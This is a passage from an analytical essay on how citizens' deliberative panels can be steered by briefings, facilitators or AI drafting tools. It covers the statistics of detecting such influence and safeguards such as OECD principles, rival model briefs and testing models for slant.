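2. A language model writes a set of candidate statements, perhaps 32, that combine these opinions in different ways.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election, and shows the group the most successful statements.
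5. The participants rank these statements themselves and criticise the winner. The system then uses their criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group votes again.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question, and participants never talk to each other directly.

Participants endorsed the system's statements more than those written by people acting as mediators, and saw them as more impartial. The groups were also less divided afterwards. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to its success.

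These results show that the system is good at writing statements people like, which isn't quite what a panel needs. A vague statement may please everyone because it avoids the point they disagree about. Tessler and colleagues found the statements informative in small groups, but warn that aiming for endorsement in much larger ones could produce bland text. They also compared the system with people playing a mediator, so we don't know how an experienced professional would have done.

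The 2024 experiments also measured opinion change. In a representative British sample, separate groups moved in the same direction on some questions. This could happen because a persuasive argument came up in every group, or because a bias in the model affected every group. The researchers found no link between bias in the statements and changes in participants' beliefs. That is reassuring, but a modest bias on any one question would be hard to detect because the groups were small and discussed many different questions.

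The initial statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave the minority more than its proportional share. Some people would call this fair, because a majority can usually protect its own interests. In a report to parliament, however, the extra weight could make a panel divided four to one look more evenly split.

### Where a drafting system can steer

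The Habermas Machine can select only from the statements it has written. If none of its 32 candidate statements proposes lowering the voting age only for local elections, for example, it can't select that compromise. Members can suggest it in their criticisms, but only if they think of it.

Prediction errors can also change the winner. Suppose three of five members prefer a statement that supports a congestion charge only after bus services improve, and two prefer one that supports it now. If the system wrongly predicts that one of the three prefers the second statement, that statement wins the simulated election by three to two. Tessler and colleagues warn that such errors may be more common for people who struggle to put their views into words or who don't write in standard English. These members would then have less influence over which statement wins.

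The rule for combining members' scores also affects which statement wins. An earlier version of the system predicted how strongly each person would agree with a statement, and its designers tried several ways of combining the scores. Suppose four members would give one statement 9, 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and another 6 each. The first has the higher average (7.25 against 6), but the second wins under a rule based only on the least satisfied member's score. Both rules are defensible. Tessler and colleagues see the choice of rule as a transparent way to decide how much protection a minority gets. That is true if the organisers publish the rule before the discussion and don't change it afterwards.

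For larger groups, they propose working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would draft a statement for each table. It would combine these statements in clusters of ten tables, then combine the ten resulting statements into one. Participants could inspect the text at every stage, which is an advantage over a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

But the stages could also magnify a small fault. Suppose one person at each of 100 ten-person tables makes the same argument, and the system tends to drop points that only one person at a table raises. The argument could then disappear from all 100 table statements, although 100 people made it. Comparing the final text with those statements would not reveal the omission, because it happened at the first stage.

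### One model at every table

A single model that moderates every table can give the whole panel a shared bias, whereas the biases of separate facilitators partly cancel out. Suppose 12 facilitators each shift opinion at their own table by a random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the shifts are independent and the tables are the same size, the panel's average shift has a standard deviation of 10/√12, or about 2.9 points. If one model instead causes the same shift at every table, drawn from the same distribution, the standard deviation is 10 points.

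Neither arrangement favours a particular side on average, but a large shift in the panel's result is much more likely with the single model. If the leans follow a normal distribution, the chance of a shift of more than 5 points in either direction is about 62 per cent with the single model and 8 per cent with the 12 people.

This comparison is generous to people because it assumes that their leans are independent, which is unlikely if they share an employer and a training course. If the correlation between any two facilitators' leans is 0.3, the standard deviation across the panel rises from 2.9 to 6.0 points:

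10 × √[(1 + 11 × 0.3) / 12] ≈ 6.0

The example probably overstates the model's risk in another way, because a model need not lean as strongly as a typical person. If its lean had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, it would be no riskier than the 12 independent facilitators. The example also assumes that the model shifts every table equally. In the charity experiment, the models seemed to amplify whatever proposals came up, which could push different tables in opposite directions.

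Organisers can test a model before the panel meets in ways they can't test a person. They could give it the transcript of a discussion about closing a town centre to cars, ask for a summary, and repeat this 400 times, varying which side speaks first or makes its case more fluently. If each summary is scored on how strongly it favours the closure, and the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, their average has a standard error of 1 point. A human facilitator would be exhausted and would have guessed the purpose of the test long before the end. So a model that has passed such a test could be a safer choice than 12 human facilitators whose leanings nobody has measured.

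The test can still miss a summary's influence, though. A summary that looks balanced to a scorer may sway panel members, and nobody in the charity experiment would have known beforehand to check for a bias against one women's fund. The result also applies only to the version and instructions that the organisers tested, and a supplier may update the model before the panel sits.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) tests how models change people's opinions. Participants chat with a randomly assigned model about proposals from past Deliberative Polls, and the researchers compare the participants' changes of opinion with those in the polls. A model passes if it shifts opinions much as a well-run deliberation did. This is a sensible benchmark if the original poll was fair, but if the poll's briefing was slanted, a model with the same slant would score well.

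### How close should AI get to the decision?

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should support deliberation because the usual methods reach too few people. The cost of trained facilitators, venues and payments limits most Deliberative Polls to a few hundred participants, whereas adding another person to a software system costs little. They want AI to translate, prompt people to reflect, summarise contributions and keep discussions civil, but not to make judgments or draw conclusions for participants. They cite an experiment in which a model suggested politer ways to phrase messages in political arguments. The conversations improved, and participants' views on the policy did not shift.

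Enríquez and colleagues propose safeguards that include having people check what the AI writes, offering several options instead of a single recommendation, and making the AI's help optional. They also want developers to judge these systems by the quality of deliberation, not user satisfaction. One reason is that people tend to see a chatbot that agrees with them as unbiased and one that disagrees as biased, even when the two are equally slanted. They acknowledge that the evidence so far comes from carefully designed settings and doesn't show that such systems already work reliably.

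Tessler and colleagues would go further and let AI draft the group's statement. They suggest letting members see and correct the system's predictions of their preferences, and letting a human mediator edit the drafts. Members could still reject whatever the system proposed. Enríquez and colleagues are warier of this use because they think AI that generates a statement of agreement risks replacing deliberation. They distinguish it from AI that finds agreement among statements people have written.

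According to Enríquez and colleagues, the philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argue that language models should be kept at a distance from formal democratic decisions, but can strengthen the informal public sphere in which citizens find information, organise and hold leaders to account. Part of their argument is that people gain the benefits of deliberation, such as understanding an opponent's reasons, by doing the work themselves. Tessler and colleagues cite Lazar and Manuali when they concede that the Habermas Machine's election is only as fair as its predictions, since it relies on predicted votes instead of votes people actually cast.

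It isn't obvious which side of this line a panel falls on. An Irish assembly only advises parliament, but it votes on a formal ballot, and its members changed a recommendation on abortion by changing the wording. Enríquez and colleagues believe their proposal respects the line because the AI supports the discussion and people make the decision. The charity experiment casts doubt on that separation, because the allocations shifted even though participants set all of them themselves.

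Supporters can fairly reply that human facilitators influence decisions too, and that for many questions the alternative to a cheap automated panel is no panel. This is a strong argument for using AI for timekeeping and translation, where the savings are large and it is easier to check for a slant. It is weaker for drafting, because a panel needs only a few pages of recommendations, which its members can write themselves. People who distrust AI may also decline to join a panel that relies on it, which would be particularly damaging if the panel's subject were AI.

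## How could anyone tell that a panel had been steered?

The charity experiment revealed the language models' influence because each group also had a round without a model. An ordinary panel meets only once, with one set of organisers, and produces a vote and perhaps two surveys. If support for a congestion charge rises from 45 to 65 per cent between the surveys, members may have learned something about traffic, somebody may have steered them, or both.

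Luskin and colleagues score how appropriate a person's attitude is by its distance from the one she would hold after unlimited information and thought. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score is 1 minus that distance. Suppose a member's support for the charge moves from 0.5 to 0.6. If her ideal attitude is 0.7, her score rises from 0.8 to 0.9, but if it is 0.4, her score falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Her survey answers are the same in both cases, so researchers can't tell from them whether she moved towards her ideal or away from it.

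Neither a change in members' opinions nor the lack of one proves whether a panel was steered. If organisers leave out a study that would have changed members' minds, they have steered the panel, even though the surveys show no change.

### Surveys with a control group

If support for the charge rises by 20 points among members and by 6 in a control group, the event probably accounts for about 14 points of the members' rise. The comparison is most reliable when a lottery decides who attends, because people who choose to spend a weekend attending may differ from those who don't.

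A control group also helps organisers separate the effect of the event from the effect of answering the same questions twice. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied two large online Deliberative Polls that Stanford ran with Meta. Disagreement fell slightly on nearly every question in the control groups, whose members had received no briefing and joined no discussion. Without that comparison, organisers might have credited the events with producing slightly more agreement.

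The remaining 14 points still combine the effects of the briefing, the speakers, the facilitators and the other members. Evidence that the change lasts doesn't separate them either, because a slanted event could also have lasting effects. *America in One Room* brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the United States, and *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects* reports that they still differed from a control group in their voting about a year later.

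Researchers can narrow down what changed members' views by adding a group that receives only the briefing, as they did at We the Citizens. If this group's views shift as far as the members' do, the briefing is probably responsible, but someone still has to read it to judge whether it was fair.

### Facilitators assigned by lot

If organisers assign facilitators to tables at random, they can compare the votes at tables whose facilitators favour an option with the votes at the other tables. The Yale researchers knew which facilitators were partisan because they had written the scripts. On a real panel, organisers would have to ask facilitators for their views before the event. They would also need the votes for each table, which a secret ballot normally hides. They could print a table number on each ballot paper, but this would reveal how everyone at a table had voted if the table was unanimous.

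The larger obstacle is the size of the panel. Suppose 96 members sit at 12 tables of eight. Six facilitators favour the congestion charge, the other six are neutral, and members would otherwise split evenly. The smallest effect that the organisers could reliably detect follows from four steps:

1. The standard error measures how much the gap between the two sets of tables would typically vary by chance. For two groups of 48 independent people who split evenly, it is √(0.25/48 + 0.25/48) = 0.102, or 10.2 percentage points.
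2. People at the same table influence one another, so eight of them provide less information than eight strangers. The intra-table correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in votes that comes from differences between tables. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction, called the design effect: 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of people at a table. With eight people and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1.7.
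3. The design effect multiplies the variance, which is the square of the standard error. The standard error therefore rises to 10.2 × √1.7, or 13.3 points.
4. Power is the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For 80 per cent power in a test at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). That is 37 points.

For example, 24 of the 48 members at the neutral tables might vote for the charge, compared with 42 of the 48 at the others, a gap of 37.5 points. The larger effects at Yale, where facilitators argued openly for one side, were only about 20 points. This panel would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a 20-point effect. The measured gap would have to be at least 26 points to be statistically significant, so a test that detected a 20-point effect would exaggerate it.

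Detecting a 20-point effect with 80 per cent power takes about 334 people, three and a half times as many. Adding tables helps more than adding people to each table:

| Design | Members | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tables of 8 | 96 | 37 points |
| 12 tables of 16 | 192 | 32 points |
| 24 tables of 8 | 192 | 26 points |
| 42 tables of 8 | 336 | 20 points |

A panel of 96 is too small at any plausible value of the assumed correlation. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.20. Across that range, the smallest detectable effect runs from 29 to 44 points.

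Two refinements to the calculation nearly cancel out. Rutterford and colleagues recommend a more cautious statistical distribution when there are few groups, which raises the 37 points to about 41. But with a gap that wide, at least one set of tables is no longer evenly split, and lopsided votes vary less. If support were as far below 50 per cent at one set of tables as it was above 50 per cent at the other, the figure would fall to about 38.

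Surveying members beforehand helps more. If their answers before and after the event correlate at 0.7, and organisers seat them at random, adjusting for the earlier answers lowers the threshold to about 31 points. This requires linking each person's earlier and later answers, which a secret ballot doesn't allow.

A facilitator who subtly favours one side might shift support at a table by only 5 percentage points. A test on the panel of 96 would then have about a 7 per cent chance of giving a significant result, barely more than the 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no steering. Detecting so small a shift reliably would take about 5,300 people. Assemblies also vote on many questions, and each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests and no steering, the chance of at least one significant result is 64 per cent.

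Statistical tests on a single assembly therefore usually can't detect steering, and a non-significant result is little evidence that none occurred. If the panel of 96 showed a gap of 10 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from −16 to 36, which includes both no effect and an effect larger than any measured at Yale. An organiser could truthfully announce that tests had found no significant evidence of steering even if the effect had been that large.

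An organiser who ran four panels of this size could combine the results and have a good chance of detecting a 20-point effect. The organiser would also need a record of the facilitators' views on each subject. Ireland would have needed most of the past decade to hold enough assemblies.

Adding more tables does not help detect a bias that all the tables share, whether it comes from the facilitators, the briefing or a single AI moderator. If support for the charge rises from 50 to 70 per cent at all 12 tables, comparing them will show no difference.

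### Running more than one panel

Organisers would have to run parallel panels with different briefings or speakers to detect a lean that all the tables share. Suppose one panel hears speakers chosen by transport economists and votes 60 per cent for the charge, while another hears speakers chosen by shopkeepers and votes 40 per cent. If chance can't explain the gap, the choice of speakers probably changed the result. The gap doesn't show which set of speakers was fair, if either was.

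Two panels are also too few. Everyone on a panel experiences the same chance events, such as an unusually persuasive member or a speaker having a bad day. With only one panel for each list of speakers, researchers can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of these events. Rutterford and colleagues advise against trials with only a few groups, partly because the groups are more likely to differ in other ways.

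The number of panels needed for a proper test depends on the design effect. If the correlation between members of the same panel is only 0.01 and each panel has 96 people, the design effect is 1 + 95 × 0.01 = 1.95. Detecting a 10-point effect would then take 16 panels, eight for each list. A common correction for small trials adds one more panel per list, for a total of 18 panels and 1,728 people.

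Few commissioners would pay for that, although an online panel would be much cheaper. Organisers could instead randomly assign participants in one large event to rival briefings, as was done with different kinds of moderation in the Finnish Citizens' Parliament.

### Did members move together or change places?

Surveys can also show whether members moved in parallel or whether supporters and sceptics traded places, which Goyal and colleagues consider different kinds of change. They measure this with Kendall's rank correlation, τ (tau). For every pair of people, they check whether the one who was more supportive before the event is still more supportive afterwards. Tau is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that reverse it, divided by the total number of pairs. A lower tau means more reshuffling, which they call opinion mixing.

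Suppose four members rate the congestion charge from 0 to 10:

| Member | Before | After moving in parallel | After changing places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Brian | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Ciara | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Dan | 8 | 10 | 6 |

The average rises from 5 to 7 in both cases, and the spread of opinion stays the same. When members move in parallel, all six pairs keep their order, so τ is 6/6, or 1. When they change places, three pairs keep their order and three reverse it (Ann and Brian, Ann and Dan, and Ciara and Dan), so τ is 0.

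Goyal and colleagues applied this measure to Meta's Community Forums of 2022 and 2023. The 2022 forum had 6,342 participants from 32 countries and a control group of 6,101. The 2023 forum, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants and a control group of 1,094.

| Forum | Median τ, participants | Median τ, control group | Questions on which participants had the lower τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.248 | 0.296 | 69 of 71 |
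| 2023 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 41 of 44 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that participants reconsidered their positions instead of drifting together. The pattern is very consistent, but the difference between participants and the control group is small. In 2022, about 35 per cent of pairs reversed their order in the control group (τ = 0.296), where people had merely answered the questions twice, compared with about 38 per cent among participants. Most of the reversals would therefore probably have happened without the event.

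τ alone can't show that a panel was steered, and Goyal and colleagues don't propose using it as a test for steering. If a slanted briefing pushed everyone two points towards the charge, members would move in parallel, as in the table. A large change in the average with unusually little reshuffling would therefore suggest a common source, but that source could just as well be a relevant fact that nobody had known. If members learned that the charge would cost half as much to run as they had thought, they might all become two points more favourable for a good reason.

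Steering can also reshuffle opinions. Suppose the briefing is slanted and only Ann, who knows nothing about traffic, believes it. She moves from 2 to 7 and the others don't move. This puts her above Brian and Ciara, so two of the six pairs reverse and τ falls to 0.33. Someone who treated mixing as a sign of genuine reconsideration would be reassured, even though the slanted briefing caused all of the change.

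Tau is most useful for deciding what to investigate. If members move in parallel on one question but not on the others, organisers have a reason to reread what the briefing and speakers said about that question. They should compare τ with a control group's, because ordinary inconsistency in people's answers also lowers τ. A panel of 96 would give a much less precise estimate than the forums, which had thousands of participants.

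### What members notice

Organisers often ask members whether the process was fair. Their answers can reveal an abusive facilitator or a speaker who refused to answer questions. But members may miss subtler influences, because people are poor judges even of whether their own opinions have changed.

Participants who don't know that their opinions have changed are unlikely to be able to report what changed them. Two Finnish panels suggest that people often misjudge whether their views have changed. In 2006, 135 people discussed nuclear power, and in 2012, 207 people discussed immigration. Afterwards, researchers asked participants whether their position had changed, and compared their replies with their answers to policy questions before and after the event. The correlation between saying that they had changed and the number of questions on which they had switched sides was only about 0.19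 on nuclear power and 0.24 on immigration. People whose views had become more extreme were more likely than others to say that their position had not changed.

Comparing fairness ratings between groups of members is more informative than taking an overall average. If people who initially opposed the charge rate the event much less fair than those who supported it, organisers should find out why. Opponents may just dislike the result, though, so it is better to collect ratings before the vote.

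Organisers could also ask each member to write down the best argument for the option she rejected. If supporters of the charge can't produce a serious argument against it, but opponents can easily produce one for it, the briefing or the speakers may have neglected the case against. That case could also just be weaker, so someone who knows the subject would have to read the answers.

### Comparing transcripts with recommendations

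Transcripts allow an outsider to trace each recommendation back to the person who first suggested it. The food-waste proposals on the Irish climate ballot, for example, came from one speaker. An outsider can also list the proposals that several tables supported and check which ones never reached the ballot. A missing proposal doesn't prove steering, because members may have dropped it for a good reason, but the organisers should be able to point to the discussion where members dropped it.

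Researchers can also connect what people say with how opinions change. Westwood (2015) did this in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* by coding who said what to whom, and argues that justified arguments matter more than gains in knowledge. Goyal and colleagues used language models to code 6,232 statements from a third online event, a 2021 forum with 617 participants from American colleges and universities. They scored each statement 0 if it opposed the proposal under discussion, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it supported the proposal.

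When a group's average score was half a point higher, its members typically moved about 0.8 points further towards the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. Members who had said nothing about the proposal moved about 0.6 points further. The relationship was stronger where speakers backed their points with examples or anecdotes, but the novelty of their arguments made no significant difference.

Either persuasion by other members or the briefing could produce this pattern. Participants answered the first survey before they received any briefing materials. If a slanted briefing won them over, they would speak in favour of the proposal and then support it in the final survey, even if nobody in the discussion had persuaded anyone. Goyal and colleagues accept that their results don't establish cause and effect, and this event had no control group.

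The coding is also uncertain. When four graduate students labelled 40 of the statements, all four agreed on only 15. The model's labels matched the other students' consensus at least as well as an individual student's did, so averages over many statements are more trustworthy than any single label.

Transcripts are probably most useful for checking facilitators, because one table produces only eight votes but hundreds of observations of how the facilitator behaved. Suppose a facilitator invites further discussion after 60 of 100 comments in favour of the charge and 40 of 100 comments against it. If the comments are independent, that 20-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points and is unlikely to be chance. The same gap in votes between two sets of six tables could easily be chance. The transcript doesn't show that the facilitator changed anyone's vote. The comments in favour may also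 have deserved more discussion, which a reviewer can judge by reading them.

This kind of check is impossible where nobody records the table discussions, as in the 2016–18 Irish assembly. Even a complete transcript contains nothing from speakers the organisers decided not to invite. To find out what the panel missed, a reviewer would need the public submissions and the list of speakers the organisers considered and rejected.

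## Which safeguards limit steering, and what does each leave open?

Steering is hard to prove once a panel has voted, so organisers and commissioners do better to limit it beforehand. Chwalisz's *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making* sets out eleven OECD principles for running a panel, several of which limit steering. The OECD drew them from nearly 300 panels and from existing guidelines, with advice from 14 practitioners and academics. The principles are a good guide to what experienced people recommend, but the OECD did not measure whether panels that follow them reach different results.

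### Organisers at arm's length

Under the OECD's principles, a team separate from the commissioner runs the panel and has the final say over the process. A minister who dislikes a speaker can complain but can't remove them from the programme. The Irish assemblies fall short of this standard because civil servants run them.

A separate team may still depend on the commissioner for money. A contractor that hopes to run the next panel has a reason to avoid speakers who would embarrass the minister, even if nobody asks it to. A permanent civil servant may find it easier to resist that pressure, since she keeps her job either way. Some of the OECD's advisers work for organisations that run panels, so the advice to use an outside team also benefits their business. The advice may well be right, but the safeguard would be stronger if the commissioner couldn't decide alone who gets the next contract.

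Arm's-length organisers also have to work with the remit they receive, even if it isn't the neutral, plainly worded question the OECD recommends.

### A briefing that opponents must agree on

The OECD suggests an advisory or monitoring board with representatives of different viewpoints, but only "depending on the context". Deliberative Polls routinely have such a board check the briefing. A stricter version would require the opposing sides to agree on the text before members receive it. Loaded wording and one-sided figures would then rarely remain, because one side or the other would have an interest in removing them.

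Requiring agreement also removes true statements that one side dislikes. Suppose a briefing has 40 paragraphs, and each board member independently accepts any given paragraph 95 per cent of the time. A board of four would accept a paragraph unanimously 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴) and block about seven of the 40. A board of ten would agree only 60 per cent of the time and block about 16. The blocked paragraphs will tend to cover the most disputed facts, which panel members probably most need to read about.

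A board can also deadlock. If the panel can't start without a signed briefing, deadlock helps whichever side prefers the current policy. Opponents of a congestion charge, for example, can stall the panel by refusing to sign. The organisers could remove this incentive by announcing in advance that they will print both sides' versions of any paragraph the board can't settle.

Printing both versions creates a different problem when one side has much better evidence. If nine studies find that a charge reduces traffic and one doesn't, two columns of equal length will make the research look evenly divided. An independent statistician could add a note on the weight of the evidence, but members would then depend on her as the Scottish jurors depended on their neutral witness. Letting both sides reply to the note would be safer.

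None of the briefing studies compared a document that opposing sides had approved with one they hadn't. The case for a board drawn from opposing sides is still strong because it takes few resources, but the board also needs some members with no stake in the main dispute to propose options that neither side wants.

### Letting members choose the speakers

The Dutch climate assembly of 2025 gave its members unusual control over whom they heard. According to Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei's *Kabinetsaanpak Klimaatbeleid* (2025), a letter from the climate minister to parliament, 175 people drawn by lot began work that January under an independent chair, Nienke Meijer. The cabinet had asked how the Netherlands could eat, use goods and travel in ways better for the climate. *Your voice has been heard* reports that members decided "as far as possible" what information they wanted and which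 experts and interest groups they would talk to. An independent advisory board checked the information for balance.

Researchers from three Dutch universities evaluated the assembly, and the government sent their reports to parliament with *Onafhankelijke evaluatie Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat* (2026). The interior ministry, which commissioned the evaluation, summarised the early findings in *Reflectie op instrument burgerberaad*. Almost all members felt that crucial parts of the process were theirs. Organisers found it difficult to provide reliable and diverse knowledge on such a polarised subject, but the ministry concludes that members' control over information and experts helped bring in different perspectives.

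The ministry had an interest in a favourable summary, but it also reports that the question proved too broad and that the assembly was controversial in parliament. The findings on ownership are good evidence that members felt in control, but they can't show whether different speakers would have led to different recommendations.

Members can choose only among people they have heard of, and somebody usually has to supply the names. The columnist Lucas Bergkamp, a fierce opponent of the assembly, claims in *Het Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat*, published in Wynia's Week, that members had to choose from a list of experts approved by officials, who had reluctantly added a few dissidents. This is one critic's account, and even he says the assembly heard from one of the dissidents, the economist Richard Tol.

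A list of that kind would leave the organisers with a lot of influence. Suppose they list 20 experts, two of whom oppose the policy, and members pick six. If members don't recognise the names and so choose at random, there is a 48 per cent chance that they will hear neither opponent. Members who know where each expert stands can make sure they hear both, so the choice would be much more meaningful if the list gave each expert's position and employer. Members could also ask campaign groups on each side directly for names.

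Members may also choose a one-sided set of speakers. If 60 per cent of them already favour a congestion charge and the whole panel votes on the speakers, the majority can pick six supporters. Reserving some places for speakers the minority chooses would prevent this. The board that checks for balance could also prevent it, but it would have to overrule the members to protect them.

How organisers treat speakers matters as well as which speakers they choose. Wynia's Week's *Doorgestoken kaart* presents complaints by Tol and another invited speaker, Marcel Crok, about how the organisers fact-checked them. The columnist alleges that the organisers produced the fact-check only when Crok's information went against the story they wanted. Whether or not the allegation is fair, a fact-check protects panel members only if the organisers announce the rules beforehand and apply them to every speaker.

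### Does members' choice make the public trust a panel?

*The Experts the People Want*, by Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik, describes a survey experiment on whether learning about the Dutch arrangement made people outside the assembly trust the experts' information more. A randomly chosen half of the respondents read that members had decided which information they received and which experts to invite, while the other half read only that experts had informed the members. The conference abstract explains this design but does not report the result. Kristof Jacobs also led the evaluation of the assembly.

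Any answer would be a finding about trust, not about steering. If officials had filled the list with one side's experts, the organisers could still have told the public truthfully that members had chosen their own speakers. Survey respondents would have read the same sentence and might have trusted the information just as much.

A similar Finnish experiment suggests that the public pays limited attention to procedure. Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, surveyed 2,992 people about a real citizens' jury on climate policy that the environment ministry commissioned and university researchers organised. They varied what respondents read about the organiser, the selection of members, the expert hearings and the jury's recommendations. Reading the recommendations and the reasons for them increased overall trust in the jury. Learning that university researchers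 had helped to run it did not, even though 80 per cent of Finns say they trust universities. Some of the procedural information increased trust among people who were critical of ambitious climate policies.

A good safeguard can reduce trust. Himmelroos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Már and Gastil in which people considered a panel less legitimate when they read that it had heard advocates for and against the proposal. Hearing both sides is one of the best protections a panel has against a one-sided speaker, but an organiser trying to maximise public trust might remove it. This matters less in the Dutch case, because the interior ministry reports that only a small part of the public knew the assembly existed.

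### Reporting whom the organisers invited

Most assemblies publish a careful account of how they selected their members, but The Loop reports that there is no transparent, detailed account of how organisers identify and choose experts, or of how they fill the roles that oversee the choice. Assemblies also leave out experts' demographic details, even when there are about as many experts as members. The article recommends setting targets for a diverse pool of experts, reporting publicly on recruitment to every role, and addressing whatever makes it hard for some experts to take part.

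Reporting speakers' demographics would help with the problem in Ireland, where members took up topics raised by female speakers less than those raised by male speakers, but it would not reveal a slant in opinion. Five women and five men of different ages and backgrounds could all work for organisations that support the same policy.

The most useful record for detecting steering is a list of everyone the organisers considered as a speaker, with the reason each person did or didn't speak. An outsider could then distinguish an opponent who was unavailable from one the organisers never approached. This fits Newig's finding that experts' influence is more pronounced when their selection is opaque. Some candidates would object to a public rejection, but the organisers could publish each candidate's field and position instead of their name.

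A list like this exposes a bias but doesn't correct it. The organisers can still invite someone else if they publish it two weeks before the hearings, but if they publish it a month after the vote, critics can use it only to attack the result.

### Rotating facilitators and giving them a script

Random assignment stops an organiser from giving the most disputed topic to a sympathetic facilitator. The researchers at Yale and in São Tomé and Príncipe both assigned discussion leaders at random, though to measure influence rather than limit it. Rotating facilitators between tables goes further, because no group spends the whole event with the same person.

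Neither method removes a lean from the panel as a whole. Suppose eight of 12 facilitators would each push their table six points towards the congestion charge over the whole event, and the other four are neutral. If they stay put, eight tables move by six points and four don't move, for an average of four. If every facilitator spends equal time at every table, all 12 tables move by about four points. The average shift is the same, but the differences between tables that might have revealed the lean are gone. An organiser who rotates facilitators therefore needs recordings or parallel panels to find out what the facilitators did.

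Scripts limit what each facilitator can add. They work best for routine steps, such as introducing the topic, giving everyone a turn and asking for arguments no one has raised yet. A full script prevents a good facilitator from following up an unexpected point and gives one author influence over every table. At Yale, the researchers introduced the bias through the scripts.

A modest version is probably best, with a shared opening and closing, random assignment, and freedom in between. The OECD also recommends asking members anonymously whether the facilitation was independent, which can identify blatant steering.

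### Giving members the final say on wording

The OECD recommends that members have the final say over the wording of their recommendations. In Ireland, members' rewording changed a recommendation on abortion, but the organisers turned down most of the amendments they suggested on climate change. The right to propose a change is therefore a weak safeguard unless members can also force a vote on it. An assembly could, for example, hold a secret vote on any amendment that ten members support.

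The Dutch members went further and developed 23 recommendations of their own, 13 of which won more than 75 per cent support, according to CE Delft's *Impact Assessment of the National Citizens’ Assembly on Climate Advice*. The interior ministry reports that members spent many more hours on the assembly than planned, and attributes this to the complexity of the question.

Members who write their own text still need help with it. *Experts and expertise in practices of citizen engagement in climate policy* found that experts influenced how recommendations were formulated as well as supplying information. If a lawyer tells members that their sentence is unenforceable, she may be right, but most of them won't be able to check. Hearing from two lawyers with different views would at least give them a choice.

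Members who control the wording still can't vote on options nobody has mentioned, and they rarely choose the order of ballots or how votes are counted. Organisers could let them vote on both procedures before the first ballot, although few members would enjoy doing so.

### What to publish and what to keep private

Publication lets thousands of outsiders look for what the members and organisers have missed. The OECD wants organisers to publish the agendas, briefing documents, evidence submissions, recordings of speakers and source of funding "in a timely manner". For outsiders to help correct omissions, that has to mean before the vote. A shopkeeper who notices that the briefing leaves out small businesses can then send in the missing figures, and the organisers can show them to members.

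Outsiders also need a way to reach the panel. Bergkamp complained in *Met het Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat misleidt de overheid de burger*, published shortly before the Dutch assembly began, that the public had no procedure for sending information to members and that this gave the government a monopoly over what they heard. The organisers later ran an online consultation, which had 32,864 participants by the interior ministry's count. This partly answered the objection, but a consultation designed by the organisers is not the same as letting outsiders send members whatever information they choose.

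Bergkamp also objected that the meetings were closed and that members were anonymous by default. But anyone who can name the members can lobby or threaten them, and a member who expects her neighbours to watch a video of the meeting may stop saying what she thinks. The OECD's compromise is to publish what speakers tell the panel but keep small-group discussions private, and to name members only afterwards and with their consent.

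Keeping table discussions private protects members from outsiders but also hides what the facilitators do. An independent reviewer could listen to recordings of the tables and report on how the facilitators behaved, without publishing what any member said. The Dutch evaluators took a related approach. They shared their findings soon after each meeting, and the organisers used them to improve the next one. A review is far more useful if it identifies problems while the panel is still meeting, provided the reviewer doesn't answer to the people she is reviewing.

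### Safeguards for AI systems

The evidence on safeguards for AI comes mostly from research and government consultations, not from panels. Human review is the best-established safeguard, because British officials already use it with the Consult tool. Researchers have also tested many models for bias. The case for rival AI briefs, published prompts and a ban on a developer's own model is inferred from these results.

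**Rival briefs from different models.** An organiser could get the rival drafts from three companies' models instead of one, though members would have three times as much to read. If each model misses a given argument 20 per cent of the time and their omissions are independent, all three will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). But the models learn from much the same text, and if half of each model's omissions are shared by all three, the figure is about 10 per cent. Using different models therefore helps most with the quirks of one company's model, and is least useful for catching arguments that few people have written down.

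**Published prompts and logs.** An advisory board needs the model's instructions and source list to trace an omission, and organisers can easily publish both. Logs of members' private questions are more sensitive. To publish them, organisers would have to remove names and warn members, and some members might then stop asking the basic questions that make a private assistant useful.

Reviewers can check a random sample of answers instead of reading them all. If 2 per cent of nearly 3,000 answers contain an obvious error or slant, a random sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Organisers could do this each evening and correct any they find in front of the whole panel the next day. A slight slant in all the answers would be much harder to find, because no single answer would look wrong.

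**Testing for slant before use.** Organisers should test the exact model version and instructions they plan to use, then freeze both until the panel ends. Opponents should write some of the test questions and keep them secret until the test. Otherwise an organiser could adjust the instructions until the model passed the known questions, without making it fairer on others. Even a good test covers only the kinds of slant that somebody thought to look for.

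**Human sign-off** is practical for a ten-page briefing, which one person can check against its sources in a day or two. Checking 2,970 live answers at a minute each would take almost 50 hours, and members would have to wait for their answers. Organisers could limit the assistant to approved answers on common questions and pass the rest to a person. Sign-off also tends to make everyone else less careful, so organisers should publish who signed and what they checked.

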